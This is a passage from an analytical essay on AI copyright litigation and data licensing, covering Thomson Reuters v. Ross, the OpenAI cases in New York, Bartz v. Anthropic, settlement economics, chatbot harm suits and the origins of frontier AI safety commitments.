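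The two Californian rulings gave developers less reason to avoid buying licences, because a licence is no longer useful evidence against its buyer if a court will not count lost training fees. A ruling that favours developers may therefore increase the number of licences while lowering their price. The Delaware ruling had the opposite effect, since it strengthened owners' claims and made each licence riskier for its buyer.

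### The Third Circuit's ruling

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld the decision against Ross. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* called it the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026) describes the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair, because Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used them for a highly similar purpose. Ross had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

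Ross argued that its customers never saw the headnotes, since it used them only in training. The court accepted that this might make the use slightly different, but treated training as one step towards a competing product. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that the use was "minimally transformative at best". The court's focus on the finished product may matter more for generative AI than the result does. A court that takes the same approach will consider what a chatbot is for, and a chatbot that summarises the day's news competes more directly with a newspaper than with a novelist.

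*AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court found the market for headnotes as AI training text to be "rapidly developing". Thomson Reuters was already training its own products on the headnotes, including an AI-powered search function called WestSearch Plus, and the court held that the absence of licences to outsiders did not disprove a market. Mills's title goes further than the ruling, which did not say that training is unfair wherever a licensing market exists. The court's own summary bases the decision on competition and similar purpose, and the training market was only part of its analysis of harm.

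The reasoning still changes Gibson's argument, in which film-makers created the market by paying for licences. The court found a developing market even though Thomson Reuters had refused to license its headnotes to Ross, based partly on what Thomson Reuters did with its own material. A developer that avoids licences to protect its fair use defence therefore gains less if a publisher can point to its own AI products. On this point, the ruling weakens the reason Meta's engineering director described for avoiding licences.

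Other parts of the opinion limit its reach. Ross's system only returned existing passages, and the court made clear that it was not deciding a case about generative AI. Thomson Reuters had asked for a narrow ruling. In its brief, quoted in Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*, it wrote "This is not a generative AI case" and accepted that copying to train AI might sometimes be fair. A narrow request is easier to grant, and Thomson Reuters develops its own AI products, so a rule against all unlicensed training might not have suited it.

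The case also fits Galanter's account of how repeat players shape the law. Thomson Reuters is a large company with a lasting interest in the rule. Ross announced in December 2020 that it was closing, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. It continued to defend itself but had no business left, so Thomson Reuters could expect little from it in damages or royalties. Thomson Reuters could still win a precedent, and it did so on unusually favourable facts, against a direct competitor that had copied its editors' work. The repeat player here was the copyright owner, although Galanter would have expected the "haves" in AI to be the developers.

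Commentators disagree, predictably, about how the Third Circuit's decision in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* will affect generative AI. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, states its view in the title of its commentary, Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use and argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Lawyers told Law360 (*3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*) that they expected parties to test the decision's reasoning almost immediately in pending AI cases.

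Only months earlier, in April 2026, the same court had held in *ASTM v. UpCodes* that a website had probably made fair use of copyrighted building standards that governments had written into law, although it republished them word for word. Ross relied heavily on that decision. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v Ross Intelligence* pointed out that the standards body in *UpCodes* had failed to prove that the website took its customers, whereas Thomson Reuters had better evidence of harm. The two rulings suggest that within the Third Circuit proof of lost business matters more than the technology. Publishers that can show falling traffic or cancelled subscriptions have therefore gained much more bargaining power than those that can't.

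Until the Supreme Court or Congress settles how courts should treat licence fees, whoever files first also gains bargaining power by choosing the court. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so copyright owners can usually sue them there, and a judge in Delaware has to follow the Third Circuit. A publisher that sues in California may get a judge who shares Chhabria's view of licence fees.

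### The OpenAI cases in New York

The largest group of cases about generative AI is before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. The Authors Guild and a group of authors sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In 2025 a federal panel sent these and related suits from other courts to Stein, who had already allowed most of the newspaper's claims to continue. The *Times* says that OpenAI copied millions of its articles and that ChatGPT can reproduce some of them almost word for word. OpenAI answers that training is fair use and that its products do not replace a newspaper.

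Both sides want Stein to rule on fair use without a trial, and their motions for summary judgment were still pending in early December 2026. People and groups outside the case had filed 56 amicus briefs. The Ross appeal, which filled the courtroom, had drawn more than 20, according to MLex's *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use not copyrightability in Ross*.

Stein must follow the Second Circuit, but not the Third Circuit or the Californian judges. The Second Circuit's *Texaco* decision made existing licences relevant, but in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006) it held that an owner cannot defeat a transformative use merely by selling licences for it. OpenAI has bought more news licences than most developers, so both precedents matter a great deal to it. Its licences will probably matter little if Stein finds its training transformative, but if he doesn't, they are a public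 record of what publishers could have charged.

The *Times* is asking for billions of dollars, and a claim that large is hard to settle. With $5 billion at stake and total trial costs of $100 million, for example, the two sides could not settle if the newspaper rated its chances more than two percentage points higher than the defendant did. Two well-advised companies reading the same conflicting rulings could easily disagree by more than that. Statutory damages also make the size of an award uncertain. US law lets an owner that registered its work in time claim between $750 and $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 100,000 registered works, the total runs from $75 million to $15 billion.

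The US government has also tried to influence how copyright applies to AI training. In May 2025 the Copyright Office said in a draft report that some training would be fair use and some would not, and that unlicensed copying is harder to defend where suitable licences are available. President Trump dismissed the head of the office the next day. In July he said that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book that their models learn from. The Justice Department has since made its own statement on AI and copyright, which Ross cited to the Third Circuit in its defence. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports that Thomson Reuters disputed in September 2026 that the statement supported Ross. The court ruled against Ross later that month. Statements like these do not bind judges, but they can make developers more confident than owners think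 is justified, and such disagreement prevents settlements.

### Licences before and after the rulings

The dates of data licences don't fit well with either the idea that doubt about copyright delays them or the idea that it produces them. If developers were waiting for clear law, we would expect them to sign few licences before the first rulings and many after them. If they were buying protection against doubt, we would expect them to sign many early and fewer after a ruling in their favour.

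| Date | Court cases | Licences |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | | OpenAI and the Associated Press |
| September to December 2023 | Authors Guild and the *New York Times* sue OpenAI | OpenAI and Axel Springer |
| April to November 2024 | | OpenAI with the *Financial Times*, News Corp, Vox Media, *The Atlantic*, Condé Nast and Hearst; HarperCollins with Microsoft |
| February 2025 | Trial court rules against Ross | |
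| May 2025 | | Amazon and the *New York Times* |
| June 2025 | Trial court rules for Meta in *Kadrey* | |
| October to November 2025 | Universal and Warner settle music cases | Licences form part of the settlements |
| December 2025 | | Meta with CNN, Fox News, *Le Monde*, People Inc. and *USA Today* |
| September 2026 | Third Circuit rules against Ross | |
| October 2026 | Canadian publishers sue Anthropic | |

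Developers signed a run of news licences in 2024, before any US court had ruled on AI training. *AI Litigation v Licensing* (2025) contrasts slow litigation with fast licensing, and finds it unusual that a wave of lawsuits and a wave of deals arrived together. Legal doubt did not stop these deals, and a favourable ruling did not stop Meta, which signed most of its news licences six months after it won *Kadrey*. This timing fits the idea that a company with a favourable ruling has less to fear from buying licences, but Meta may simply have wanted news for its chatbot by then.

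It is too early to know how the Third Circuit's decision has affected licensing. Before the ruling, the law firm Stevens & Lee predicted in *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* that a win for Thomson Reuters would speed up licensing. Five weeks after the ruling, *News generative AI deals revealed* (Tobitt, 2026), the trade magazine Press Gazette's running list of deals and lawsuits between publishers and AI companies, had two new deals at the top, both with Google, alongside two new lawsuits, against Anthropic and the browser company Brave. Such contracts take months to negotiate, so work on both deals probably began before the court ruled.

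The list also counts against the prediction, from Marco and Walsh's economic model of patents, that an owner with several paying licensees would hesitate to sue. News Corp has licensed its content to OpenAI and Meta and is suing Brave. CNN has a deal with Google and is suing Perplexity, an AI search company. USA Today Co has a licence with Meta and has sued OpenAI. The *Times* has a licence with Amazon and is suing several other companies.

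There are two likely reasons. First, the suits against Brave and Perplexity are largely about copying articles from websites and passing them on, so a defeat there would not settle whether training is fair use. Second, licences help to pay for litigation. The *Times* reported spending $10.8 million on its AI lawsuits in 2024, while the *Wall Street Journal* put the *Times*'s income from Amazon at $20 million to $25 million a year. Fiss worried about claimants who can't pay for a case, but income from licensing to one developer can fund a suit against another.

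### What the licences cost

Few companies publish the terms, so most figures come from journalists.

| Seller | Buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Google | about $60m a year |
| News Corp | OpenAI | over $250m across five years, partly in credits |
| News Corp | Meta | up to $50m a year |
| *New York Times* | Amazon | $20m to $25m a year |
| Bennett, Coleman (*Times of India*) | OpenAI | about $5m a year |
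| Indian Express Group | OpenAI | about $3m a year |
| HarperCollins | Microsoft | $5,000 per book for three years, half to the author |

News Corp offers a rare comparison because it licensed similar material before and after the first rulings. OpenAI agreed in 2024 to pay it roughly $50 million a year. Meta, which had won *Kadrey* by the time it signed, agreed to pay up to the same amount. If the price had depended mainly on the chance of losing in court, Meta should have paid noticeably less. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two contracts may cover different uses and Meta may pay less than the maximum.

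The differences between sellers fit the bargaining-power view better. An owner that could fund a long lawsuit can negotiate a large annual fee on its own. Smaller publishers have more often sued together to share the cost. Tobitt lists more than 30 US local newspaper companies, with about 400 titles between them, that have sued OpenAI and Microsoft. However, large publishers also have more to sell, so their larger fees don't prove that legal threats raised the price.

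One licence can set the price of another without any lawsuit. Individual authors had little idea what their books were worth as training data until HarperCollins's offer gave them a figure, as Tech Policy Press' *How the Emerging Market for AI Training Data is Eroding Big Tech's* observes. Agencies such as Created By Humans, which licenses authors' books singly and in batches, can now quote that figure. Photographers and video makers have formed similar agencies. Claimants in later cases already cite the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay book authors in 2025 as another reference point. Each of these developments makes a training market look more established, as Gibson's theory predicts.

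### Deals that end a lawsuit

Some licences come out of lawsuits. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha* ended its case against OpenAI by signing an agreement with the company, shortly after announcing a separate deal with Google. In June 2024 the three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio, two start-ups whose models generate songs. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both start-ups the following month.

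These agreements paid for past copying and also changed the products. Udio stopped letting users download their songs and agreed to launch a new service trained on licensed music. Suno agreed to replace its existing models with licensed ones and to restrict downloads. Artists can choose whether the new services may use their voices and names. A court could have awarded damages or ordered the companies to stop, but it probably could not have designed a joint product. No judge had ruled on fair use in these cases, so the start-ups settled because the outcome was in doubt, not because they had lost.

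Suno and Udio were more likely to settle than frontier developers because songs are their only product, three companies control most of the recordings they need, and a large award of statutory damages could have bankrupted them. Investors may also have preferred a company with a licence to one facing a lawsuit, even if the licence made it smaller. OpenAI has many products, thousands of possible claimants and far more money, so a similar deal with one publisher would leave most of its legal risk.

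### Fresh access or legal cover

Developers may be paying for access, which has little to do with copyright law. Even if training is fair use, publishers do not have to supply clean copies of their articles. They can put them behind a paywall, block the programs that collect text from websites, or sell a live feed. A chatbot that answers questions about the day's news needs articles published that day, and fair use does not guarantee access to them. Annual fees, deals with daily publishers, live display rights and Meta's spending after *Kadrey* all fit this explanation.

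Other deals are harder to explain this way. HarperCollins licensed Microsoft to use older non-fiction books, which change little and which Microsoft could have bought in a shop. *Folha* signed with OpenAI to end a lawsuit. Most contracts probably cover both access to data and the settlement of legal claims. Suppose a developer values a news archive and feed at $10 million and, while the law is unclear, values settling the publisher's claim over past copying at $30 million. It would pay up to $40 million for both. If a court then ruled that training was fair use, the most it would pay would drop to $10 million. Deals would continue after any ruling, so a count of deals can't show which motive is stronger.

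Renewals would be better evidence of what developers are paying for. News Corp's contract with OpenAI runs until 2029, and the HarperCollins licences last three years. If the price of old material collapses after a ruling in developers' favour while the price of live news holds steady, legal protection was a large part of what they were buying.

Owners are also trying to establish a legal right to control access to their material. Reddit accuses Perplexity of using other companies' scraping tools to get around its access controls, and Tobitt reports that a judge found the claim plausible enough to continue. The Canadian publishers suing Anthropic say that it scraped their sites against their terms of service and got past technical barriers. Mills notes that this is a separate claim from copying, so a developer that won completely on fair use could still lose a case like this. If these claims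 succeed, publishers that can restrict access to their material will be able to charge for it whatever courts decide about training, but authors whose books already circulate in pirated copies will still depend on the fair use rulings.

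## When AI lawsuits settle, and what settlement leaves undecided

Courts can rule on fair use only if the parties don't settle first. The timing of a settlement therefore matters as well as its price, because it determines which questions a judge has answered and which remain open for later cases.

### How often lawsuits settle

Lawyers often say that 95 percent of lawsuits settle. Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker (2024), in *Settlement as Construct*, trace the figure to studies that counted every case without a trial as a settlement. They used machine learning to search 11 million entries from federal court dockets, the running records of each case, and found signs that the parties had resolved something themselves in about 57 percent of civil cases. That figure includes partial settlements, which remove one claim or one defendant while the rest of the lawsuit continues.

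Settlement rates depend on the type of case. Barkai and Kent studied 4,000 dockets from Hawaii's courts in *Let's Stop Spreading Rumors About Settlement and Litigation* and found that 88 percent of tort cases settled, compared with about half of most other civil cases. Suits over injuries from chatbots may therefore settle more often than commercial disputes over data, although most of Hawaii's tort cases presumably arose from ordinary accidents.

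The legal scholar Eisenberg breaks down by stage how 1,672 federal employment discrimination cases from 1988 to 2003 ended. Judges dismissed 19 percent at the start, half of all cases settled early, and 18 percent ended when the employer won summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Of the 229 cases that survived every attempt to end them, more than half (129) settled and the other 100 went to trial. Similarly, a 2009 study cited by Alexander and colleagues found that many cases across federal courts settle shortly after a judge refuses to dismiss them or to grant summary judgment.

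### Which disputes reach trial

The disputes that go to trial are not a random sample. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued this with a model that places each dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct was from the legal standard. In a negligence case, a defendant that took less care is further towards the losing end. Both sides know where the standard is, but each estimates the case's position with some error.

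Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* illustrates the result with two pairs of litigants. In the first pair, the plaintiff thinks the case falls exactly on the legal standard and so gives itself a 50 percent chance of winning. The defendant's estimate is one standard deviation lower, which puts the plaintiff's chance at 16 percent. In the second pair, the two estimates are just as far apart, but both fall well on the defendant's side of the standard. The plaintiff puts its chance at 2.2 percent and the defendant puts it at 0.1 percent. In the running example of a $100 million claim and $10 million of combined trial costs, the sides can settle if their estimates of the plaintiff's chance differ by no more than ten percentage points. The first pair differ by 34 points and go to trial, while the second differ by two points and can settle, so errors of the same size lead to trial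 only when the case is close.

Priest and Klein were writing about doubt over the facts. If the legal standard is itself in doubt, as it is for AI training, more disputes will look close and more should go to trial. The resulting rulings will also come mostly from borderline cases, because developers whose copying looks clearly unlawful will tend to pay and copyright owners with hopeless claims will tend to give up. Early judgments are therefore a poor guide to how the typical dispute would end.

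Klerman and Lee report that a large body of evidence supports this selection effect, but find modest support for the model's prediction of win rates near 50 percent. In Eisenberg's employment cases, for example, plaintiffs won 32 of the 100 trials.

### Waiting for a ruling

Settlements tend to cluster just before trial. Spier (1992), in *The Dynamics of Pretrial Negotiation*, showed that this can happen when one side has private information, and that if each round of talks costs money, settlements cluster at the beginning as well as the end. A 1983 study found that 70 percent of civil cases in Arizona settled within 30 days of the trial date and 13 percent settled on the day of trial.

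*Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism* (Vasserman and Yildiz, 2018), which cites the Arizona figures, attributes delays in settlement to overconfidence. It reports a survey in which American lawyers with at least ten years' experience put their chance of reaching the goal they had set for a case at 63 percent on average, but 55 percent reached it. In the paper's model, optimistic parties each expect decisive public information to arrive before the trial and favour their own side, so they may prefer to wait for it. They settle as soon as it arrives.

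Suppose a coming ruling will make a claim worth either $100 million or nothing. The plaintiff sees a 60 percent chance of a ruling in its favor and the defendant sees a 40 percent chance, so their estimates of the claim's value differ by $20 million. If the ruling has a 10 percent chance of coming in any given month, waiting another month seems worth $2 million to the two sides together. They will wait if their combined legal bills for that month are lower than $2 million and settle if they are higher. Very optimistic parties keep waiting until the trial, and moderately optimistic ones settle shortly before it.

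This is a reason to expect AI cases to settle soon after important rulings. But the model assumes that the information reveals exactly what the court will decide. A trial judge's ruling on fair use, which an appeal court may reverse, reveals much less.

### Clearer patent law and faster settlement

American patent law offers a test of how clearer law affects settlement. Before 1982, regional appeals courts heard patent appeals, and results were much harder to predict in some regions than in others. Congress then sent the appeals to a single new court, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. Galasso and Schankerman (2010), in *Patent thickets, courts, and the market for innovation*, studied patent suits in federal trial courts from 1975 to 2000 and found that disputes settled faster after the change.

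*Patent Thickets and the Market for Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2008), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the new court shortened the average dispute by about six months in the simplest estimate and by nearly eight in the preferred one. The effect was almost twice as large in the regions where outcomes had been least predictable, which suggests that clarity mattered, not just some other change in the early 1980s. The share of suits that reached a court's final decision fell from 17.2 to 5.9 percent.

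The new court also favoured patent holders more than its predecessors had. In Galasso and Schankerman's model, a bias toward either side speeds up settlement by making the outcome easier to predict, and its direction affects only who gets the better terms. But a rule that favours patent holders also encourages them to sue. Patent suits rose from about 185 a year to 550 in the period from 1983 to 1994. Clearer law made each suit less likely to reach a final decision, but multiplying the number of suits by the share decided gives a little over 30 decisions a year both before and after the change.

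Galasso and Schankerman also found that disputes ended sooner when the company accused of infringing needed rights from many different owners, because each owner's patent then added less value. Training data could be an extreme case, since a developer can do without almost any single book. Deals with thousands of owners could still take a long time in total, even if each one were quick, and they found that dividing up patent rights reduced total delay in some technologies but not in others.

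### Two bargaining experiments

Real cases differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate why they settle. *The Role of Judicial Discretion in Dispute Settlement* (Andreoni and Madoff, 2007) used a laboratory experiment to test one possible reason why disputes over wills often go to trial: a judge can only uphold or reject a will, so one side gets everything. In one county's records, about 40 percent of these disputes went to trial, whereas a court had to resolve fewer than 8 percent of other civil cases.

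They argued that winner-takes-all rulings magnify overconfidence. In their example, each side believes there is a 60 percent chance that the judge will find its case the stronger one. If the judge can divide the money in proportion to the strength of each case, the two sides' expectations differ by 10 percent of the stake. If the winner takes everything, they differ by 20 percent, so the legal costs avoided by settling must be twice as large to make a settlement worthwhile.

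In pairs, eighty students at the University of Wisconsin played a brother and sister arguing over $400,000 of their late mother's money. Each pair had 15 minutes to reach an agreement in an online chat. Each student earned $3 for every $100,000 they received and paid a small penalty if the pair went to court. For half the pairs, a judge would award the whole sum to one sibling, while for the other half the judge could divide it. A real state judge read the materials and supplied the decisions.

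Ten of the 20 pairs settled when the judge could divide the money, compared with five of the 20 pairs under the winner-take-all rule. The paper's simplest test overstates the significance of this difference, because it appears to count both members of each pair separately. Counted by pairs, the difference is only marginally significant, though it becomes larger and clearer after adjusting for how far apart the two players' views of the case were. The evidence that the winner-take-all rule delays settlement is weaker. Andreoni and Madoff report that pairs under that rule reached their agreements later, but the agreements they list came only 20 seconds later on average, with 4 minutes 22 seconds left on the clock instead of 4 minutes 42 seconds. Most of the effect on delay comes from counting pairs that never settled as having used all their time.

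A second experiment compared optimism with risk aversion, which in theory makes settlement easier. Dickinson's *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes* measured both traits in the same people, who first chose between safer and riskier lotteries. Then 63 pairs bargained for 15 rounds over how to divide $2. In five rounds, pairs that failed to agree got nothing. In the other ten, a computer divided the money for them at random around an even split, with a narrow spread in five rounds and a wide spread in five. Before each of those ten rounds, the players said what division they expected from the computer on average.

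Pairs failed to agree in 18 percent of rounds when failure meant getting nothing, 57.7 percent when the computer's range was narrow and 61 percent when it was wide. The last two rates are too close to show that a wider range causes more disputes. The wider range did make players more optimistic, roughly doubling the gap between what the two sides expected, and a larger gap made a dispute more likely. Risk aversion had no clear effect on the number of disputes, though more risk-averse sellers settled on worse terms.

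Dickinson concludes that reducing uncertainty encourages settlement better than increasing it does, which agrees with the patent evidence. However, participants in the experiment played for about a dollar a round, and people may behave very differently when a loss could bankrupt their company.

### *Bartz v. Anthropic*: the ruling

The authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic on 19 August 2024 for copying their books to train its AI model, Claude, according to a report in *The Bookseller* reproduced in drwebdomain.blog's *Media Roundup & Statements* (2025). The facts come mainly from Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), issued in the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

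In early 2021 an Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. That June he took at least five million copies from a pirate library called LibGen, and in July 2022 the company took at least two million more from another, PiLiMi. Later, according to an internal document, the company became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In February 2024 it hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project to find another source of books. He asked major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. Anthropic instead spent many millions of dollars on printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, and it kept the pirated copies.

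Legal doubt therefore made Anthropic more careful, but only about the books it acquired from then on. Deleting the old files would have cost little compared with buying and scanning millions of books. Instead, the company planned to keep everything forever, which turned out to be the more expensive choice.

On 23 June 2025, Alsup held that training Claude on the authors' books was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use. He also found that scanning the printed books was fair, because Anthropic had replaced print copies it owned with more convenient digital ones and had not passed them on. But he found that fair use did not excuse building a permanent library from pirated copies. The authors had not alleged that Claude ever gave users copies of their books, so he did not consider that question.

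The ruling removed training from the dispute but left the claims over the pirated library, so the trial would mostly decide how much Anthropic owed. Under Andreoni and Madoff's argument, that should make a settlement easier because the question was no longer all-or-nothing, though the range of possible awards was still enormous.

### *Bartz v. Anthropic*: the settlement

On 17 July 2025 Alsup allowed the three authors to represent everyone who owned rights in the LibGen and PiLiMi books that met certain conditions. *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes the final class as owners of books on an agreed list, each with an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent. *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, the preliminary approval order, explains that the owner also had to have registered the copyright within a time limit.

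This certification changed the amount at stake far more than the fair use ruling had. Alsup's order lists six books by the three authors among the pirated copies. At the legal maximum of $150,000 a book, those six could bring $900,000, probably less than the cost of taking such a case to trial. The final list contained 482,460 works, about 80,000 times as many.

The two sides agreed in late August to settle for $1.5 billion, less than six weeks after class certification and more than three months before the trial was due to begin in December. Alsup gave preliminary approval in September. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) gives the number of works, so the settlement can be compared with what a jury could have awarded.

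| Award per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $0.36 billion |
| About $3,100, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the maximum without wilful infringement | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), a Reuters story, puts the possible damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Damages for the works on the final list could not have reached that amount. Some of the more than seven million pirated copies were duplicates or did not qualify for the list, and the story's figure may include them.

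The settlement is about four times the minimum award and 2 percent of the maximum. If the class was sure of at least the minimum and had a 1.6 percent chance of the maximum, the average award at trial would have been $1.5 billion. The chance of a large award was surely higher than that, because Anthropic had recently lost its main defence on the pirated library and its own documents showed that it knew the books were pirated.

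The class still had good reasons to accept. According to evidence before Alsup, Anthropic's revenue was over $1 billion a year, so it could not have paid an award anywhere near $72 billion in full. An appeal court could also have reversed the class certification or the ruling on the pirated library. Anthropic faced a small chance of ruin, and a company in that position will pay a great deal to avoid a trial. Risk aversion probably helped to produce this settlement, unlike in Dickinson's experiment.

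Judge Araceli Martinez-Olguin, who took over after Alsup retired, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Pawlak (2026), in *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*, reports that she overruled all 53 objections. She told objectors who thought the sum was too small that they had not made "a realistic assessment of the overall risks and rewards" of a trial. She also awarded the authors' lawyers about $101 million of the $187.5 million they requested.

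Owners claimed payment for 440,490 works, or 91.3 percent of the list. Claim rates in class actions are usually far lower, averaging below 10 percent by some estimates. After fees and expenses, the whole fund goes to those who claim, so each claimed work should bring about $3,200 before expenses. The high response suggests that owners did not consider the payment trivial, but few of them had a realistic alternative. Owners of 1,802 works, about 0.4 percent of the list, gave up their share and kept the right to sue separately.

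### What the release covers

When a class settles, its members give up the claims listed in the release. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, the Anthropic release covers only the company's past acquisition and copying of the listed books, up to 25 August 2025. Authors can still sue over Claude's output and anything Anthropic does later. A proposed settlement over Google's book-scanning project failed in 2011 partly because it would have released future claims. Limiting the release made the Anthropic settlement easier to approve, but it also means Anthropic's $1.5 billion payment did not include a licence.

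Because the case settled, no appeal court reviewed Alsup's view that training on books is fair use, or considered whether a developer may download pirated books if it uses them only for training and then deletes them. The piracy question also mattered to Meta, which had used pirate libraries too and won a ruling from Judge Chhabria two days after Alsup's decision. The case also did not address what happens when a model's output competes with the books it was trained on, which Chhabria thought was authors' strongest argument.

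When the settlement won final approval, Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, said that Alsup's ruling on training "remains the law today". But the ruling does not bind other courts, and the only appeal court decision so far is the Third Circuit's against Ross, two months later. Still, Anthropic kept a favourable ruling on training that the class can no longer appeal, and it paid to end the part of the case it was losing, as Galanter's theory of repeat players would predict. Anthropic may not have planned this, since the size of the possible award was reason enough to settle.

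The terms of Anthropic's settlement are public, so other authors can ask for $3,000 a book, although no court has decided that a pirated book is worth that much. The $750 statutory minimum is the most common award in copyright cases, according to the approval order that the Authors Guild quotes. A developer could therefore argue that Anthropic overpaid, perhaps because it faced claims over so many books.

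### Claims over harm to users

At least one lawsuit over harm to users has followed a similar course. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to a chatbot on the company's service, Character.AI. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had hired them and licensed the company's technology.

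The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of them. She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She also let Garcia argue that the app was a defective product, where the complaint concerned the app's design rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed.

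In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families who had brought similar suits in other states. Conway's ruling had decided only that the case could continue, so the settlement left open whether a chatbot's words count as speech under the First Amendment, whether a jury would have found the design defective, and whether Google would have shared the liability. The companies did not publish the terms, whereas the amount of the Anthropic settlement is public. A family that sues a chatbot company next year can cite Conway's reasoning but has no figure to start from, while the company knows what it paid.

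Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his death in a California state court in August 2025. Seven more suits against the company followed in California that November, some over suicides and others over mental breakdowns that the plaintiffs blame on ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam's death and said that Adam had misused ChatGPT.

Facing several similar suits makes it harder for OpenAI to settle just one, because paying only the Raines would encourage other claimants. OpenAI could avoid part of this problem by settling with all the families together, as Character Technologies and Google did, but that would cover only people who have already come forward.

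Even a jury verdict would establish little law. A jury in a negligence case decides whether one company was careless towards one person, and it doesn't have to give reasons. Lawyers could use the verdict to estimate what similar claims might be worth, which would help them settle later cases. Only an appeal could produce a rule that other courts had to follow, and the losing side would have to bring one and not settle while it was pending.

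### Whether AI cases settle before anyone sets a rule

*Bartz* and *Garcia* both settled after a judge's early ruling and before a jury or an appeal court had considered either case. Other prominent AI cases have gone differently.

| Case | Early ruling | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Training fair, pirated library not; class certified (June and July 2025) | Settled August 2025 |
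| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Most claims could continue (May 2025) | Settled January 2026 |
| Universal and Warner against Udio and Suno | None on fair use | Settled October and November 2025 |
| *New York Times* v. OpenAI | Most claims could continue (2025) | Fair use motions pending in December 2026 |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Copying not fair use (February 2025) | Appeal court agreed, September 2026 |

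The music companies settled without any ruling on fair use. The *Times* and OpenAI got a similar ruling to the one in *Garcia* but kept litigating. One difference is that the *Times* can afford a long case and wants a rule as well as money, while OpenAI would face claims from many other publishers if it paid. By the time the Ross case reached an appeal court, the defendant had closed its business and had little left to offer in a settlement.

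The timing in *Bartz* suggests that class certification may have prompted the settlement, which came 39 days later. If the two sides had been equally likely to settle on any day between the filing of the suit and the start of December 2025, the chance of their settling in those 39 days would have been about one in twelve. But one case chosen because it settled can't establish a pattern. Trial was also approaching, and Spier's model would predict a settlement around then whatever the ruling. *Garcia* is weaker evidence, since more than seven months passed between the ruling and the settlement.

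The parties resolve all or part of more than half of federal civil cases, so a few AI cases would probably settle even if rulings had no effect. A proper test would compare how often AI cases settle in the months before and after a ruling, across several dozen cases. It would miss disputes that ended before anyone sued, including any that the parties announced as data licences.

A class settlement also does not always prevent a precedent. Some authors and publishers who opted out of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement have sued the company themselves, and their suits were still pending in July 2026. They turned down about $3,000 a book, so they presumably expect more from a trial or care about the legal rule a court would set. If one of them loses on fair use and appeals, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, could review the question the settlement left open.

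## Whether safety commitments get firmer or vaguer once they can be enforced

Unlike settlements, safety commitments concern what a developer will do in the future. Until 2025, no law aimed at frontier AI required developers to make or keep them. California, New York and the European Union have since made some of these commitments legally binding. The threat of a penalty gives a company a reason to keep its commitments, but also a reason to word them so that they are hard to violate.

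### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 the White House secured voluntary safety commitments, which no statute then required, from leading AI companies. In one, the companies agreed to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that this commitment mentioned the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, as one way to develop shared standards.

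The major American developers made a more specific promise at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Each agreed to maintain and follow a safety framework setting out the precautions it would take if a model crossed a stated level of risk. The research organisation METR had introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one.

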